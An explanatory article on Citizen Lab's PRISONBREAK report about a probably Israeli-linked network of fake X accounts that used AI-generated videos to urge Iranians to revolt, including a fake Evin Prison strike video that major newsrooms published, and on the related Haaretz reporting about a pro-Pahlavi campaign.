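# Media and political reaction to PRISONBREAK, the deepfake operation aimed at Iranians

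## The network and the Citizen Lab report

Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter). From January 2025, the accounts posed as ordinary Iranians, posted in Persian and urged Iranians to revolt against the Islamic Republic. Their operators routinely used AI-generated video. Citizen Lab judged that the Israeli government, or a contractor working closely with it, most likely ran the network, but could not establish this conclusively.

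*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), published on 2 October 2025, classed PRISONBREAK as an influence operation, a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Citizen Lab's current web version, credited to Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), is dated 14 October. That cannot be the date of first publication, because the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted the report on his blog on 7 October, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025).

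Citizen Lab, led by Ronald Deibert, investigates digital threats to democracy and human rights, and had previously exposed disinformation from the Iranian side. It investigated PRISONBREAK with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub in South Carolina. The Hub grew out of a partnership between Darren Linvill, a professor of communication, and the economist Patrick Warren, who began working together in 2017 and exposed more than three million tweets by Russian trolls. The Hub also studies both sides of this conflict, and its *Media Forensics Hub Reports* include a 2026 paper by Ella Murray and Linvill on an operation affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's regime.

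### The two wars

The report centres on the Twelve-Day War. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and Iran answered with missiles and drones. Israel said it aimed to damage the nuclear and missile programmes, but many observers suspected that it wanted to bring down the regime, because it also bombed oil facilities and the state broadcaster, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up to their rulers. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

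The day before the ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, a prison notorious for torture where the Islamic Republic holds political prisoners, journalists and dual nationals. Iranian authorities said 80 people were killed. The Israeli military described the prison as a "symbol of oppression for the Iranian people". Prominent Iranian human rights defenders, including the Nobel laureate Narges Mohammadi, condemned the strike as a serious violation of humanitarian law. That day, the fake accounts called on the people of Tehran to go to Evin and free the inmates, which is presumably where the name PRISONBREAK comes from.

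The ceasefire lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second and much larger war with air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A two-week truce began on 8 April, and the United States extended it indefinitely on 21 April. It collapsed on 8 July, three weeks after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the war. On 5 December 2026 there was still "no end in sight", according to PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile as leaders at Doha Forum* (2026). Everything in Citizen Lab's report predates the 2026 war, but much of the reaction to the report came after the war began.

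### From 37 accounts to 53

Linvill's team at Clemson spotted the first 37 accounts and referred them to Citizen Lab. The accounts posted during the same hours of the day, from X's website, which fewer people use than the phone app. Their profile pictures were stolen or did not identify anyone, and their biographies contained no identifying details. They posted the same content, including identical strings of hashtags. All of them joined X in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025.

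Citizen Lab's researchers archived posts and videos and collected each profile's public details by hand, including creation dates, links and the partly masked email addresses behind the accounts. Clemson supplied the bulk data through a third-party platform with authorised access to X, and the researchers used it to work out posting times and shared hashtags. To judge whether a video was AI-generated, they looked for common errors such as malformed fingers or crowds that move unnaturally, checked whether the picture or sound looped, and used online detection tools. These methods can establish only a likelihood, and Fittarelli and colleagues mostly word their findings accordingly.

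The final list has 53 accounts. The researchers estimate that 99.5% of the network's posts date from January 2025 or later, and the few earlier ones were all reposts of other people's material. Twenty-three of the accounts joined in August 2023, which looks like bulk registration.

The Citizen Lab report is inconsistent about two accounts. Fittarelli and colleagues write that every confirmed account joined between February and December 2023, but their appendix gives February 2025 for one of them, NPiruzi, in both the PDF and the web version. The date may be a slip for February 2023, when two other listed accounts joined, or NPiruzi may have joined later than the rest. The researchers also describe @nnikafaz43 as part of PRISONBREAK when they discuss one of its videos, but they leave it off the list. Neither inconsistency affects the question of who ran the network, but they are a reason to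 prefer "more than 50" to an exact count and to treat "all created in 2023" as true of 52 of the 53 listed accounts.

### What the accounts posted

The posts followed the war closely. On 13 June, as the first Israeli bombs fell, the network shared at least nine posts with scenes of supposed chaos in Iran, among them a burning military vehicle. Fittarelli and colleagues could not verify any of this footage and thought it possible that AI had produced some of it. (In a caption elsewhere they call the nine videos "likely" AI-generated, which is a stronger claim.)

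Two days later, the accounts posted about queues at banks. They told followers to withdraw their money, said the regime was stealing it in order to escape, and showed crowds at banks beginning to riot. At least two of these posts contain signs of AI use. In one video, a body in the queue blurs and loses its shape.

From 20 to 22 June the network pushed the hashtag "8 o'clock cry", which asked people to go out on their balconies at eight each evening and shout "Death to Khamenei", a form of protest Iranians had used before. The researchers counted at least nine videos and 23 posts of people supposedly doing so. The fakery mostly relied on older techniques than deepfakes. Three accounts claimed to have filmed the chanting in their own neighbourhoods, but each had taken a clip that someone outside the network had posted five or six days earlier. One of the clips came from VOA Farsi, the Persian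 service of the US broadcaster Voice of America. Another video combined sound from the VOA clip with different, looping footage. In another, the chanting stops for about three seconds while the picture continues and someone, presumably the video's maker, speaks in the background.

The operators also posted fake items under the names of news outlets. On 16 June the account @KarNiloufar posted a screenshot of a BBC Persian article about senior officials fleeing the country. To explain why nobody could find the article, the account claimed that the BBC had deleted it within five minutes. Two fake BBC Persian videos followed later in the month. The BBC told Citizen Lab that it had published none of these items. The accounts also posted headlines attributed to Afkar News, with links that led to no article.

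After the ceasefire began, the accounts first questioned the ceasefire and posed as Iranians whose salaries had not arrived. Over the summer they turned to the water and power shortages. These shortages were real, and in July officials had warned that Tehran's water might run out within weeks. One AI video showed Khamenei stealing water from a baby.

The most elaborate production was a music video, shared by several accounts in August 2025, in which the singers Mehdi Yarrahi, Toomaj Salehi and Shervin Hajipour appear to perform Hajipour's "Baraye", the anthem of the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022–23. The operators rewrote the lyrics as a direct call for an uprising. The video contains visible AI errors. Salehi's neck tattoo doubles in one shot and disappears in another, and a second Hajipour walks backwards through the scene. All three men live in Iran and have spent time in prison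 for supporting the protests, so a fake video of them calling for revolution carried an obvious risk for them. A court had sentenced Salehi to death in 2024, but the sentence was overturned on appeal.

Few real people seem to have responded to the campaign. When the report went to press, the song had 466 views on YouTube. The posts that called on people to go to Evin drew almost no views, likes or shares from real users, except for one by @KarNiloufar that had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The balcony videos reached between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, far above the accounts' normal level, but at least one had few likes or replies for its view count. The operators boosted their posts by resharing one another's and placing them in X Communities, which are discussion groups that any user can set up. Three of these groups, with between 2,900 and 6,700 members each, were for opponents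 of the regime. A fourth, with 17,600, was for gaining followers by following other members. Fittarelli and colleagues suspect that the operators may also have paid for promotion.

View counts also don't show how many viewers were in Iran. Alberto Fittarelli, the lead author, said more bluntly in a podcast interview a month later that the campaign "never had any traction in real life", a remark quoted in Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025).

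### What each clue can show

Fittarelli and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the accounts were coordinated and inauthentic, meaning that they pretended to belong to people who did not exist or did not run them. Identifying who runs an operation, which researchers call attribution, is a separate judgement, made with a stated degree of likelihood. Most of the clues are much stronger evidence that the accounts were coordinated than of who coordinated them.

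The network usually became active at about 9:30 in the morning, Tehran time, wound down after 6:30 in the evening and was nearly silent overnight. Unconnected people posting when they felt like it would not keep such regular hours, so the pattern looks like staff working a shift. The hours fit a working day in Iran, and fit slightly better in the time zone half an hour behind it. That zone includes Israel in summer, but also most of the Middle East and parts of eastern Europe and East Africa. The hours are also limited evidence of location because anyone who wanted to reach Iranians would post while Iranians were awake, wherever the office was.

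At least 75% of the posts came from X's website. Since most people use X on a phone, this suggests people working at desktop computers, each perhaps running several accounts. It doesn't indicate which country they were in.

The email addresses are a better clue. X shows only a masked version of the address behind an account, and for about half of the network the mask showed a domain of the same length beginning with "b". No common webmail service matches it. Two different domains could produce the same mask, but chance is unlikely to have given about half of 53 supposedly unrelated Iranians obscure providers with the same initial and number of letters. Identifying the domain might have led to its owner, but the researchers never did, so the addresses only link the accounts to one another.

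The evidence from the accounts' shared habits is also partly circular. Linvill's team picked the first 37 accounts because they posted at the same hours, used the website and had been dormant since 2023, so finding those habits in the completed network partly reflects how the accounts were chosen. Fittarelli and colleagues do not explain what test an account had to pass as the list grew from 37 to 53. The email domain was not among the criteria, so unlike the posting hours, it is new evidence.

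The network's apparent foreknowledge of the Evin strike moves the argument from coordination towards Israel. @KarNiloufar posted a deepfake of the bombing (AI-made footage that appears to record something real) about 45 minutes after the first bombs, while the strikes were still going on. A second video, professionally edited, followed within an hour of the last bomb. Fittarelli and colleagues infer that the operators knew about the strike in advance and had prepared for it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because they allow that a professional group could conceivably have worked that fast without notice, though they think this less likely. The network also had images of chaos ready on 13 June, the morning of a surprise attack, which gives their view some support. If the operators did have advance knowledge, the only candidates are Israel and whomever Israel had told.

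### The account @TelAviv_Tehran

Citizen Lab also examined @TelAviv_Tehran, an X account that it did not count as part of PRISONBREAK. The account joined X in May 2025 and promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Its presenter is "Sarina", a supposed reporter from Iran whom the account describes as AI-generated. Its videos mock Iran's leaders and call for their overthrow.

Several things connect it with the network. It posted its own AI video of Evin burning four minutes after @KarNiloufar's deepfake appeared. According to the report's appendix, it and PRISONBREAK accounts shared five of the same videos, including the altered "Baraye" and a parody of the film *Downfall* with Khamenei in Hitler's place. The researchers also examined the accounts that had reposted one of its messages. They could see 83 of the 163 accounts and judged that 70 of these were the kind that sell engagement.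 All 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

The complete overlap of 70 accounts shows that someone probably bought engagement for both @TelAviv_Tehran and the network from the same supplier. Firms that sell reposts have more than one customer, so the two may have had different buyers. @TelAviv_Tehran also behaved differently from the network in some respects, and its registration address seems to be an ordinary Gmail one. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude with "medium confidence" that the account and the network were at least partly coordinated. They apply that rating only to this link.

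### Three candidate governments

To decide who was behind PRISONBREAK, the researchers compared three hypotheses: the Israeli government, acting directly or through a contractor; the US government; and some other government. They used a technique from intelligence work called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst takes each piece of evidence and asks whether it fits each candidate. The misfits matter most, because evidence that fits every candidate cannot separate them. Their ten judgements, in shortened form, were these:

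| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | fits | either way | does not fit |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli strikes | fits | either way | does not fit |
| Professional use of AI video | fits | fits | fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | fits | fits | fits |
| Open calls for an uprising | fits | fits | either way |
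| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | fits | either way | does not fit |
| Activity began on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | fits | either way | either way |
| Posting hours match a Middle Eastern working day | fits | either way | fits, for some governments in the region |
| Resemblance to campaigns attributed to Israel | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake Evin video | fits | either way | does not fit |

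Israel fits all ten, and Fittarelli and colleagues rate its responsibility as highly likely. Another government fails on five and gets a low rating. The United States fails on only one, and they rate its likelihood as "medium-high". They attach no numbers to these labels, so it is unclear how far apart "high" and "medium-high" are meant to be. A hurried reader could easily miss the American rating, since the key findings at the front of the report name only Israel.

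The case for US responsibility is that the United States had the technical means and might have known of Israel's plans, and that its president had posted in favour of regime change by 22 June. Against this, the researchers note that Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Qatar in September 2025 appears to have surprised US officials, so American foreknowledge of Israeli operations cannot be assumed. Their text also describes the foreign minister's repost, the promotion of a pro-Israel account and the Middle Eastern posting hours as inconsistent with US responsibility, but in their table all three could go either way.

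Some of the rows are also weaker than they look. Prior knowledge and synchronised posting are nearly the same evidence, since the researchers inferred the knowledge from the timing. The pro-Israel account is @TelAviv_Tehran, so that row is no stronger than the medium-confidence link it relies on. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fake video about an hour after it appeared and never retracted it, but he may have believed it was real, as journalists did. Only the resemblance to other campaigns points away from the United States, and resemblance is weak evidence. Fittarelli and colleagues cite an investigation by Jack Poulson and Lee Fang into Persian-language advertisements that apparently sought recruits for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A commenter under Schneier's post recalled that the Stanford Internet Observatory had earlier described American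 fake accounts aimed at Iran. If that is right, the United States has a precedent too.

All three hypotheses concern governments. The table has no column for a private group acting alone, such as exiled opponents of the regime or Israeli volunteers. Fittarelli and colleagues address that possibility only in their conclusions, where they call it highly unlikely that anyone without advance knowledge could have prepared the material so quickly. This argument again relies on the timing of the Evin video. The contractor version of the Israeli hypothesis has more support, because reporters and platforms had previously exposed two Israeli firms, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, that sold covert influence campaigns worldwide and advertised connections to Israeli intelligence. Much less is known about operations that the Israeli state runs itself.

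Israel remains the best explanation on this evidence. It is the only candidate that nothing in the table contradicts, and the only one that certainly knew about the strike beforehand. But the researchers write, "At present, we cannot conclusively attribute PRISONBREAK." X holds the data that might settle the question, such as the accounts' full registration details, and restricts what outside researchers can see. The report's wording is also stronger in the key findings than in the conclusions, so accurate quotations from the two can leave different impressions. In the key findings, the best-supported hypothesis is that an Israeli agency or a closely supervised subcontractor "is directly conducting the operation", while in the conclusions the timing suggests "some kind of connection to the Israeli state".

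The Citizen Lab researchers had medium confidence in the link with @TelAviv_Tehran. They rated Israel's responsibility on a different scale, likelihood, and chose its highest rating. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, mixes up the two judgements in the case summary on its *Iranian diaspora* page, which says the researchers assessed Israeli involvement "with medium confidence".

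## June 2025: a fake video of the Evin Prison strike reaches the news

On 23 June 2025, the day Israel bombed Evin Prison, news organisations in several countries published a fake video of the strike as real. The six-second video looks like black-and-white security camera footage and shows an explosion blowing apart the prison's entrance. The investigation into PRISONBREAK began when researchers noticed how a number of X accounts were interacting with the video, which led them to the network.

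### 23 June in Tehran time

The bombing lasted about an hour. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) timed it from satellite images, heat data, informed sources and the first posts online. Fittarelli and colleagues timed the accounts' posts. Together with the posts of two Israeli ministers, their work gives this sequence:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 a.m. | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 a.m. | @kavehhhame, a PRISONBREAK account, announces an explosion at Evin |
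| 12:05 p.m. | @KarNiloufar posts the fake footage of the strike |
| 12:06 p.m. | An unconnected account posts what seems to be real footage of the aftermath |
| 12:09 p.m. | @TelAviv_Tehran posts its own AI video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 p.m. | The strikes end |
| 12:36 p.m. | The network starts telling people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |
| about 1:10 p.m. | Foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar posts the fake footage |
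| 1:21 p.m. | Defence minister Israel Katz confirms the attack |

(The time of Sa'ar's post comes from its identification number, which X generates from the moment of posting.)

The 11:52 post is weak evidence of advance knowledge, because bombs had been falling for 35 minutes and anyone living nearby could have heard them. The argument for advance knowledge depends on the video posted at 12:05. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* confuses the two posts, giving 11:52 as the time of the fake video and placing it "just minutes" after the bombing began.

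### Two videos from one account

@KarNiloufar posted two easily confused videos about Evin that day. The first is the fake security-camera footage, which purports to show the strike. The newsrooms' mistake involved only this video, and Fittarelli and colleagues give no view count for it. The second video mixes AI-generated imagery with apparently real footage of security officials abusing detainees, and its caption calls on Iranians to go to the prison and free the inmates. This video drew the 46,000 views.

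@TelAviv_Tehran's clip of the burning prison is a separate production again, although that account also posted the fake strike footage at about 2:30 p.m.

Other accounts in the network backed up the strike footage by claiming to have heard the explosions. The network's accounts then called on people to march, assuring them that "the attack will end now" and "the area is safe". The operators could not have known that the area was safe. Iranian police announced the next day that their bomb squad had disposed of two unexploded missiles inside the prison grounds, according to Human Rights Watch.

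Iran International's *Israel targets administrative sections of Iran's Evin Prison, no casualties among inmates* mentions groups of prisoners' relatives and worried residents who tried to reach Evin. Nothing connects them with the posts on X, and they had good reason to go anyway. Security forces took control of the prison that afternoon and moved the inmates elsewhere.

### Who published the footage

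*Fact check* (2025), published by the German broadcaster DW on 27 June, lists the New York Times, the BBC and the German channel ARD among many outlets that featured or referred to the footage. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) add Sky News in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*. Both work for WITNESS, which promotes the use of video to defend human rights. Fittarelli and colleagues link to a Newsweek article as their example.

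Outlets gave different sources for the footage. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran's notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* introduced it as "the moment" the missile hit and credited Sa'ar's post. GB News's *Iran's Evin Prison gates explode after Israeli forces strike* (Pearce, 2025) called it "CCTV footage of the prison", as if the prison's own camera had recorded it.

Three more reports probably refer to the same clip, though their descriptions are too brief to be certain. At 1:46 p.m. Tehran time, little more than half an hour after Sa'ar's post, India's Lokmat Times cited CCTV footage from the scene in *Israel Blows Up Evin Prison in Tehran in Latest Attack; Visuals Surface* (2025). The Jerusalem Post mentioned "footage from the attack" without naming a source, and Israel Hayom (2025) credited "Arab media". None of the three reports traces the footage to a witness or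 to anyone with access to a camera at the gate.

Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, and CNN may also have spread the fake video. According to *Packed with politicians, journalists and artists*, a report by the Albanian outlet Alfapress, IRIB released footage of "the moment the entrance gate" was hit, and CNN verified it. If this was the same clip, Iranian state television helped spread a fake that its enemies were using to call for revolution, and CNN vouched for it. But the footage Alfapress describes, with black smoke covering the entrance, could equally be genuine, so the report is not enough to conclude that either broadcaster spread the fake.

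The New York Times, the BBC and ARD had deleted the footage and added disclaimers by the time DW published its check. It is unclear whether the smaller outlets did the same. X relied on Community Notes, corrections that users write and attach to posts. Its spokesperson told CBS News, for the article *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, that some AI-generated videos of the war had received such notes. TikTok said it had removed some of the videos.

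The BBC's English-language service had shared the clip, but its Persian service publicly labelled it "fabricated" on 25 June. The PRISONBREAK network also used the clip in one of its counterfeit BBC Persian bulletins, which was titled as a daily summary of attacks on the regime's "repressive forces".

### Sa'ar's post

In his message, Sa'ar accused Iran of continuing to target civilians, "including this morning", and gave Israel's response as "Viva la libertad, carajo!" The phrase is Spanish for "Long live freedom, damn it!" and is a slogan of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Sa'ar did not mention the video in the text or say where he got it, but followers would almost certainly have taken it for footage of the strike.

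According to Amnesty International (2025), Sa'ar posted the video minutes after Katz named Evin among Israel's targets in a post of his own. Human Rights Watch places Katz's confirmation slightly after Sa'ar's post. Either way, a senior member of the government that had just bombed the prison had publicly shared a video of the bombing, so an editor could reasonably have mistaken it for official material.

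Neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on the video's authenticity when CBS News reported on it that week. Sa'ar does not appear to have explained his post since.

### How verifiers identified the fake

The most persuasive evidence that the video is fake is a photograph of the prison entrance that DW's fact-checkers found in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023, apparently taken from an X post of that January. The video matches it down to the missing tiles on the left of the entrance and the bare shrubs in the lower right corner. Bare shrubs indicate winter, but Israel struck in late June, and photographs from Iranian news agencies after the attack show trees and bushes at the prison in full leaf.

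CBS News also reported an incorrect sign above the door and inconsistencies in the explosion. Alimardani and Gregory traced still images of the gate in the clip to a 2021 article. The dates 2021 and 2023 need not conflict, since a stock picture of a famous prison can circulate for years. Alimardani and Gregory concluded that the clip was likely AI-made, and the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a panel of forensic experts that WITNESS runs, agreed. Amnesty's analysts also concluded that someone had manipulated the footage, likely from an old photograph of the gate. DW lists the French newspaper Libération, the Belgian broadcaster VRT and ABC News Australia among the outlets that judged the video inauthentic.

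The video is therefore almost certainly fake, and it is very likely, though less certain, that AI made it. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote on 24 June that heavy compression made the file hard to analyse. He thought it more likely than not that someone had given the old photograph to an image-to-video generator, a tool that animates a still picture. Amnesty referred only to digital manipulation. Fittarelli and colleagues call the clip AI-generated without qualification, which is stronger wording than most of the June and July checks used.

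### Why it passed

Most fakes can be exposed by checking whether the event happened. That check could not expose this video, because Israel had bombed Evin, Iran's judiciary confirmed the strike, and the main entrance was in ruins. An editor would also have had to check whether the footage itself was authentic.

Genuine footage of the attack existed almost from the start, but it showed smoke and damage, so newsrooms that wanted the moment of impact had few alternatives to the fake. Fittarelli and colleagues found an apparently authentic video of the aftermath on X, posted one minute after the fake. A Tehran resident sent WITNESS a clip of smoke over the prison, filmed from a nearby flat. Human Rights Watch verified two videos of the wrecked entrance, one of which went online at 3:01 p.m., almost three hours after the fake.

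Iran's internet restrictions contributed, though perhaps less than one would expect. The government had imposed a near-total blackout by 18 June, but Alimardani and Gregory report that some connectivity had returned on 21 June, two days before the strike. Iranians could again send out videos, as the WITNESS contact did, but presumably fewer were online than usual, so foreign journalists had fewer people to ask.

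The security-camera format also helped the forgers, because viewers expect poor pictures from such cameras. The low resolution looked natural and hid errors. A reverse image search would have led a journalist to the old photograph, but DW notes that the lack of colour and the poor quality made such searches harder.

Even specialists could struggle to verify footage of this kind. On 15 June Iranian state media had circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, filmed from a screen playing CCTV footage. Some of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's tools detected signs of AI, but Farid and BBC Verify found no conclusive evidence of fakery. As at Evin, the strike itself was real. The Evin video was easier to check because verifiers could find the picture the forger had used.

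Newsrooms knew that AI fakes were circulating. In BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, Emmanuelle Saliba of the analyst group Get Real said this was the first conflict in which she and her colleagues had seen generative AI used at scale. One image of missiles falling on Tel Aviv drew 27 million views. But many of the fakes that BBC Verify examined exaggerated the success of Iran's counter-attack, so a reporter watching for invented Iranian victories might not have suspected a modest clip of a confirmed Israeli strike.

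The clip also matched the first accounts of the damage. Iranian state media said the strike had damaged only the front gate, according to Lokmat Times, and Iran International reported that the detention blocks were intact and no inmates had been hurt. The Jerusalem Post repeated Iran International's report that Israel had aimed at the gate to spare the prisoners. These accounts were badly wrong. Human Rights Watch later identified eight apparent impact sites across the compound. The bombs had wrecked the medical clinic and the visitation hall during visiting hours, and Iranian officials confirmed the deaths of five prisoners. As Alimardani and Gregory point out, the fake depicted a clean precision strike, so a viewer who believed it was misled about the attack as well as the footage.

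### Early theories about its origin

Researchers suspected a coordinated network within days, more than three months before Citizen Lab published its findings. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub told CBS News that the account that posted the strike video "bears marks of being inauthentic", and that a coordinated network on X was amplifying some of the war's AI-generated videos, along with messages from the Iranian opposition, to undermine confidence in Iran's government. The hub's Darren Linvill cited another clip as a "perfect example". In it, an AI-generated woman reports from outside the burning prison. He said it was not clear who was behind the videos. Nobody at Clemson publicly named Israel at this stage, and a reader of the CBS article might well have suspected Iranian exiles.

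In an investigation published on 22 July, Amnesty found that the strike video first appeared on Persian-language Telegram channels, but could not trace it further back. Fittarelli and colleagues treat @KarNiloufar as the original sharer and do not address Amnesty's finding. Both accounts could be right, because @KarNiloufar's profile linked to a Telegram channel where the operators could have posted the video first. But if an unconnected channel had the video earlier, @KarNiloufar may have copied it. Whoever made the video would then have had even less time, so how they made it so quickly would still need explaining, but they need not have belonged to the network. Amnesty named no channels and gave no posting times, so it is not possible to tell from its report which explanation is right.

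On 28 July, Alimardani and Gregory already called the clip "the Israeli footage" because Israel's foreign minister had posted it. They offered no evidence about who had made it.

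## October 2025: the first news reports

The Israeli daily Haaretz and its business paper, TheMarker, published their own investigation alongside the Citizen Lab report. They had found another network of fake Persian-speaking accounts, indirectly funded by the Israeli state, that promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Some of the first news reports on PRISONBREAK relied more on the Haaretz article than on the Citizen Lab report, and several writers treated the two operations as one.

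Citizen Lab dates its report to Thursday 2 October, but Haaretz reported that it came out on Friday. Time zones probably explain the difference. Alberto Fittarelli's Bluesky thread summarising the report is timestamped 3:32 a.m. on 3 October (Fittarelli 2025). If that is universal time, it was still Thursday night in Toronto and already Friday morning in Israel.

### The Pahlavi campaign

*عودة الشاه* ("The Return of the Shah") (Gur Megiddo, 2026), the Arabic translation of the Haaretz article, starts with Pahlavi's first official visit to Israel, in early 2023. His host was Gila Gamliel, then intelligence minister, of Prime Minister Netanyahu's Likud party. When a reporter asked how people had reacted to the trip, Pahlavi said the response was largely positive and told the press to look at social media: "The answer is right before your eyes."

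Five people with direct knowledge of the project told the papers that it had recruited native Persian speakers. Three of them tied it to this network, which they had seen promoting Pahlavi. The operators ran fake accounts on X and Instagram and used AI tools to write messages and produce content. According to the sources, the work began after the Gaza war broke out in October 2023, as part of a larger Israeli campaign that also operated in English and German. The project therefore can't explain the reactions Pahlavi pointed to in early 2023, although some of the accounts already existed then.

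A private entity that receives government support paid for the campaign, and outside contractors, who could also work for other clients, did at least some of the work. Megiddo names neither the entity nor the contractors, so the funding claim depends on anonymous insiders. Two sources said the operators also tried to boost Gamliel's posts. Some of the people involved disliked the pressure to promote a serving minister with partly taxpayers' money.

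Haaretz had already exposed part of this network. Two independent researchers, Nitzan Yasur and Gil Feldman, found it, and the reporter Bar Peleg described it as a possible foreign operation whose intended audience was unclear. The researchers were led to it by an AI-made video that Gamliel posted on 30 June 2025, a week after the Evin strike. The video shows her, Netanyahu and Pahlavi walking through a free Tehran with their spouses. It drew far more views than most of her posts, and the accounts promoting it led the researchers to a wider set of nearly a thousand suspected fake accounts. Megiddo cautions that these did not all belong to one campaign.

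That video is the only AI-made video promoting Pahlavi that Megiddo describes. A minister posted it under her own name, but the accounts that spread it hid who was behind them. In PRISONBREAK, by contrast, fake accounts posted the deepfakes.

Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told the papers that Israel's open support for Pahlavi was a mistake. He said that most Iranians want change but not a restored monarchy, and that this support strengthens Khamenei's claim that Israel and the United States want to turn Iran back into a client state.

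### How far the two operations overlap

Haaretz and TheMarker began looking into Persian-language campaigns after Citizen Lab's researchers passed them information. The newspapers later saw Citizen Lab's findings and say they spent several weeks verifying them independently. Megiddo treats the networks as distinct, noting that the accounts Citizen Lab found are not the ones that promoted Gamliel.

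There is some evidence that PRISONBREAK was connected to the Pahlavi campaign. A few PRISONBREAK accounts occasionally used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi, shared Pahlavi's photographs and speeches, and called for the monarchy's return. People familiar with Israel's Persian-language campaigns told the papers that some of these accounts showed signs of taking part in the Pahlavi campaign. The network that the Israeli researchers found also included posts resembling PRISONBREAK's calls to march on Evin.

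The hashtag is weak evidence because genuine monarchists use it, and anyone posing as an Iranian opponent of the regime might too. The insiders' claim is stronger, but Megiddo doesn't say how many accounts they meant or how they could tell. The same contractor may have run both networks, two contractors may have worked for the same client, or one team may have copied the other's material.

On everything else that Megiddo and Fittarelli and colleagues describe, the operations differ:

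| | PRISONBREAK | The Pahlavi campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | Revolt against the Islamic Republic | Restore the monarchy under Reza Pahlavi |
| Size | 53 listed accounts | Unknown; part of a set of nearly 1,000 suspected accounts |
| Accounts opened | 2023, with one possible exception | Many in 2022, and more than 100 during the war of June 2025 |
| Start of activity | January 2025 | After October 2023 |
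| Main evidence | Timing of posts, account details, faked videos | Five insiders, and researchers' analysis of accounts |
| Who was behind it | Most likely Israel's government or a contractor, but unproven | Contractors, with money from a state-supported private entity |

Fittarelli and colleagues do not mention Pahlavi. Their closest reference is a video, shared by both a PRISONBREAK account and @TelAviv_Tehran, which ends with the claim that Iran looks forward to "a brave, new leader", who is not named. IBTimes UK later called the campaigns "separate but linked", which is fair if "linked" means only the traces Megiddo reports.

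Haaretz also added to Citizen Lab's findings. Megiddo reports that nearly ten groups on the messaging app Telegram, connected to the network's X accounts, encouraged protests over water, failing infrastructure and corruption. One of the invented women on X also ran an Instagram page and a Telegram group for women, where real Iranian women were invited to share their stories in a "safe space". Citizen Lab's appendix lists only one Telegram channel, which was linked from @KarNiloufar's profile. Its address begins with "Womens", so it may well be the same group. If so, the operators could have used it to collect personal details from women living under a government that punishes dissent, though Megiddo doesn't report that anyone did.

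### Retellings of the Haaretz article

*Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy*, in the Beirut-based L'Orient Today, treats the Citizen Lab report as supporting research for the Haaretz investigation, and so assigns the fifty or so accounts that Citizen Lab found to the Pahlavi campaign. It says that a private contractor created them and that they coordinated to amplify Gamliel's posts, but Megiddo uses that amplification to tell the two networks apart. It also describes all of the accounts as linked to @TelAviv_Tehran, whereas Citizen Lab had only medium confidence in partial coordination. Its dates for the accounts are correct.

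Dawn, Pakistan's best-known English-language newspaper, distinguished the two operations more clearly. Its *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025), published on 4 October, describes "parallel investigations" and introduces Citizen Lab's network as a separate discovery. But the headline presents both operations as aiming to restore the monarchy, and a line beneath it calls Pahlavi the "exiled Shah", a title that belonged to his father. The article later lists the video of Gamliel in Tehran among the tactics of "the operations", so readers cannot tell which operation produced it.

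Dawn also reported that the PRISONBREAK accounts became active in "early 2024", a year too early. The mistake seems to be Dawn's own, since Megiddo and L'Orient Today both gave the correct year.

Dawn and L'Orient Today both repeat the claim that many of the accounts used AI-generated profile photos. Both probably took it from Haaretz, where Megiddo presents it as one of the ways Citizen Lab recognised the fakes. In the Citizen Lab report, Fittarelli and colleagues reviewed all 53 profile pictures and made no such finding. They found that 30 partly or completely hid the person's face and two came from stock-photo sites. Reverse image searches turned up a large majority on Pinterest, a site where users collect and share images. Some pictures on Pinterest are AI-made, so the claim could still be true of a few accounts.

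Other small errors spread the same way. The fake "Baraye" video shows three singers, but Megiddo, Dawn and L'Orient Today mention only one. Megiddo and Dawn give the report's title as "Prison Break".

Shorter summaries did not separate Citizen Lab's findings from Haaretz's. *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Promotes Reza Pahlavi on Social Media* (2025) is an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, credits Citizen Lab and Haaretz jointly with finding Israeli-backed networks that used deepfake videos to promote Pahlavi. The Greek newspaper To Vima went further and described the Haaretz exposé as being about a "massive Persian-language deepfake video campaign" to make Pahlavi shah. That description combined the deepfakes from Citizen Lab's findings with the demand for a shah from Haaretz's.

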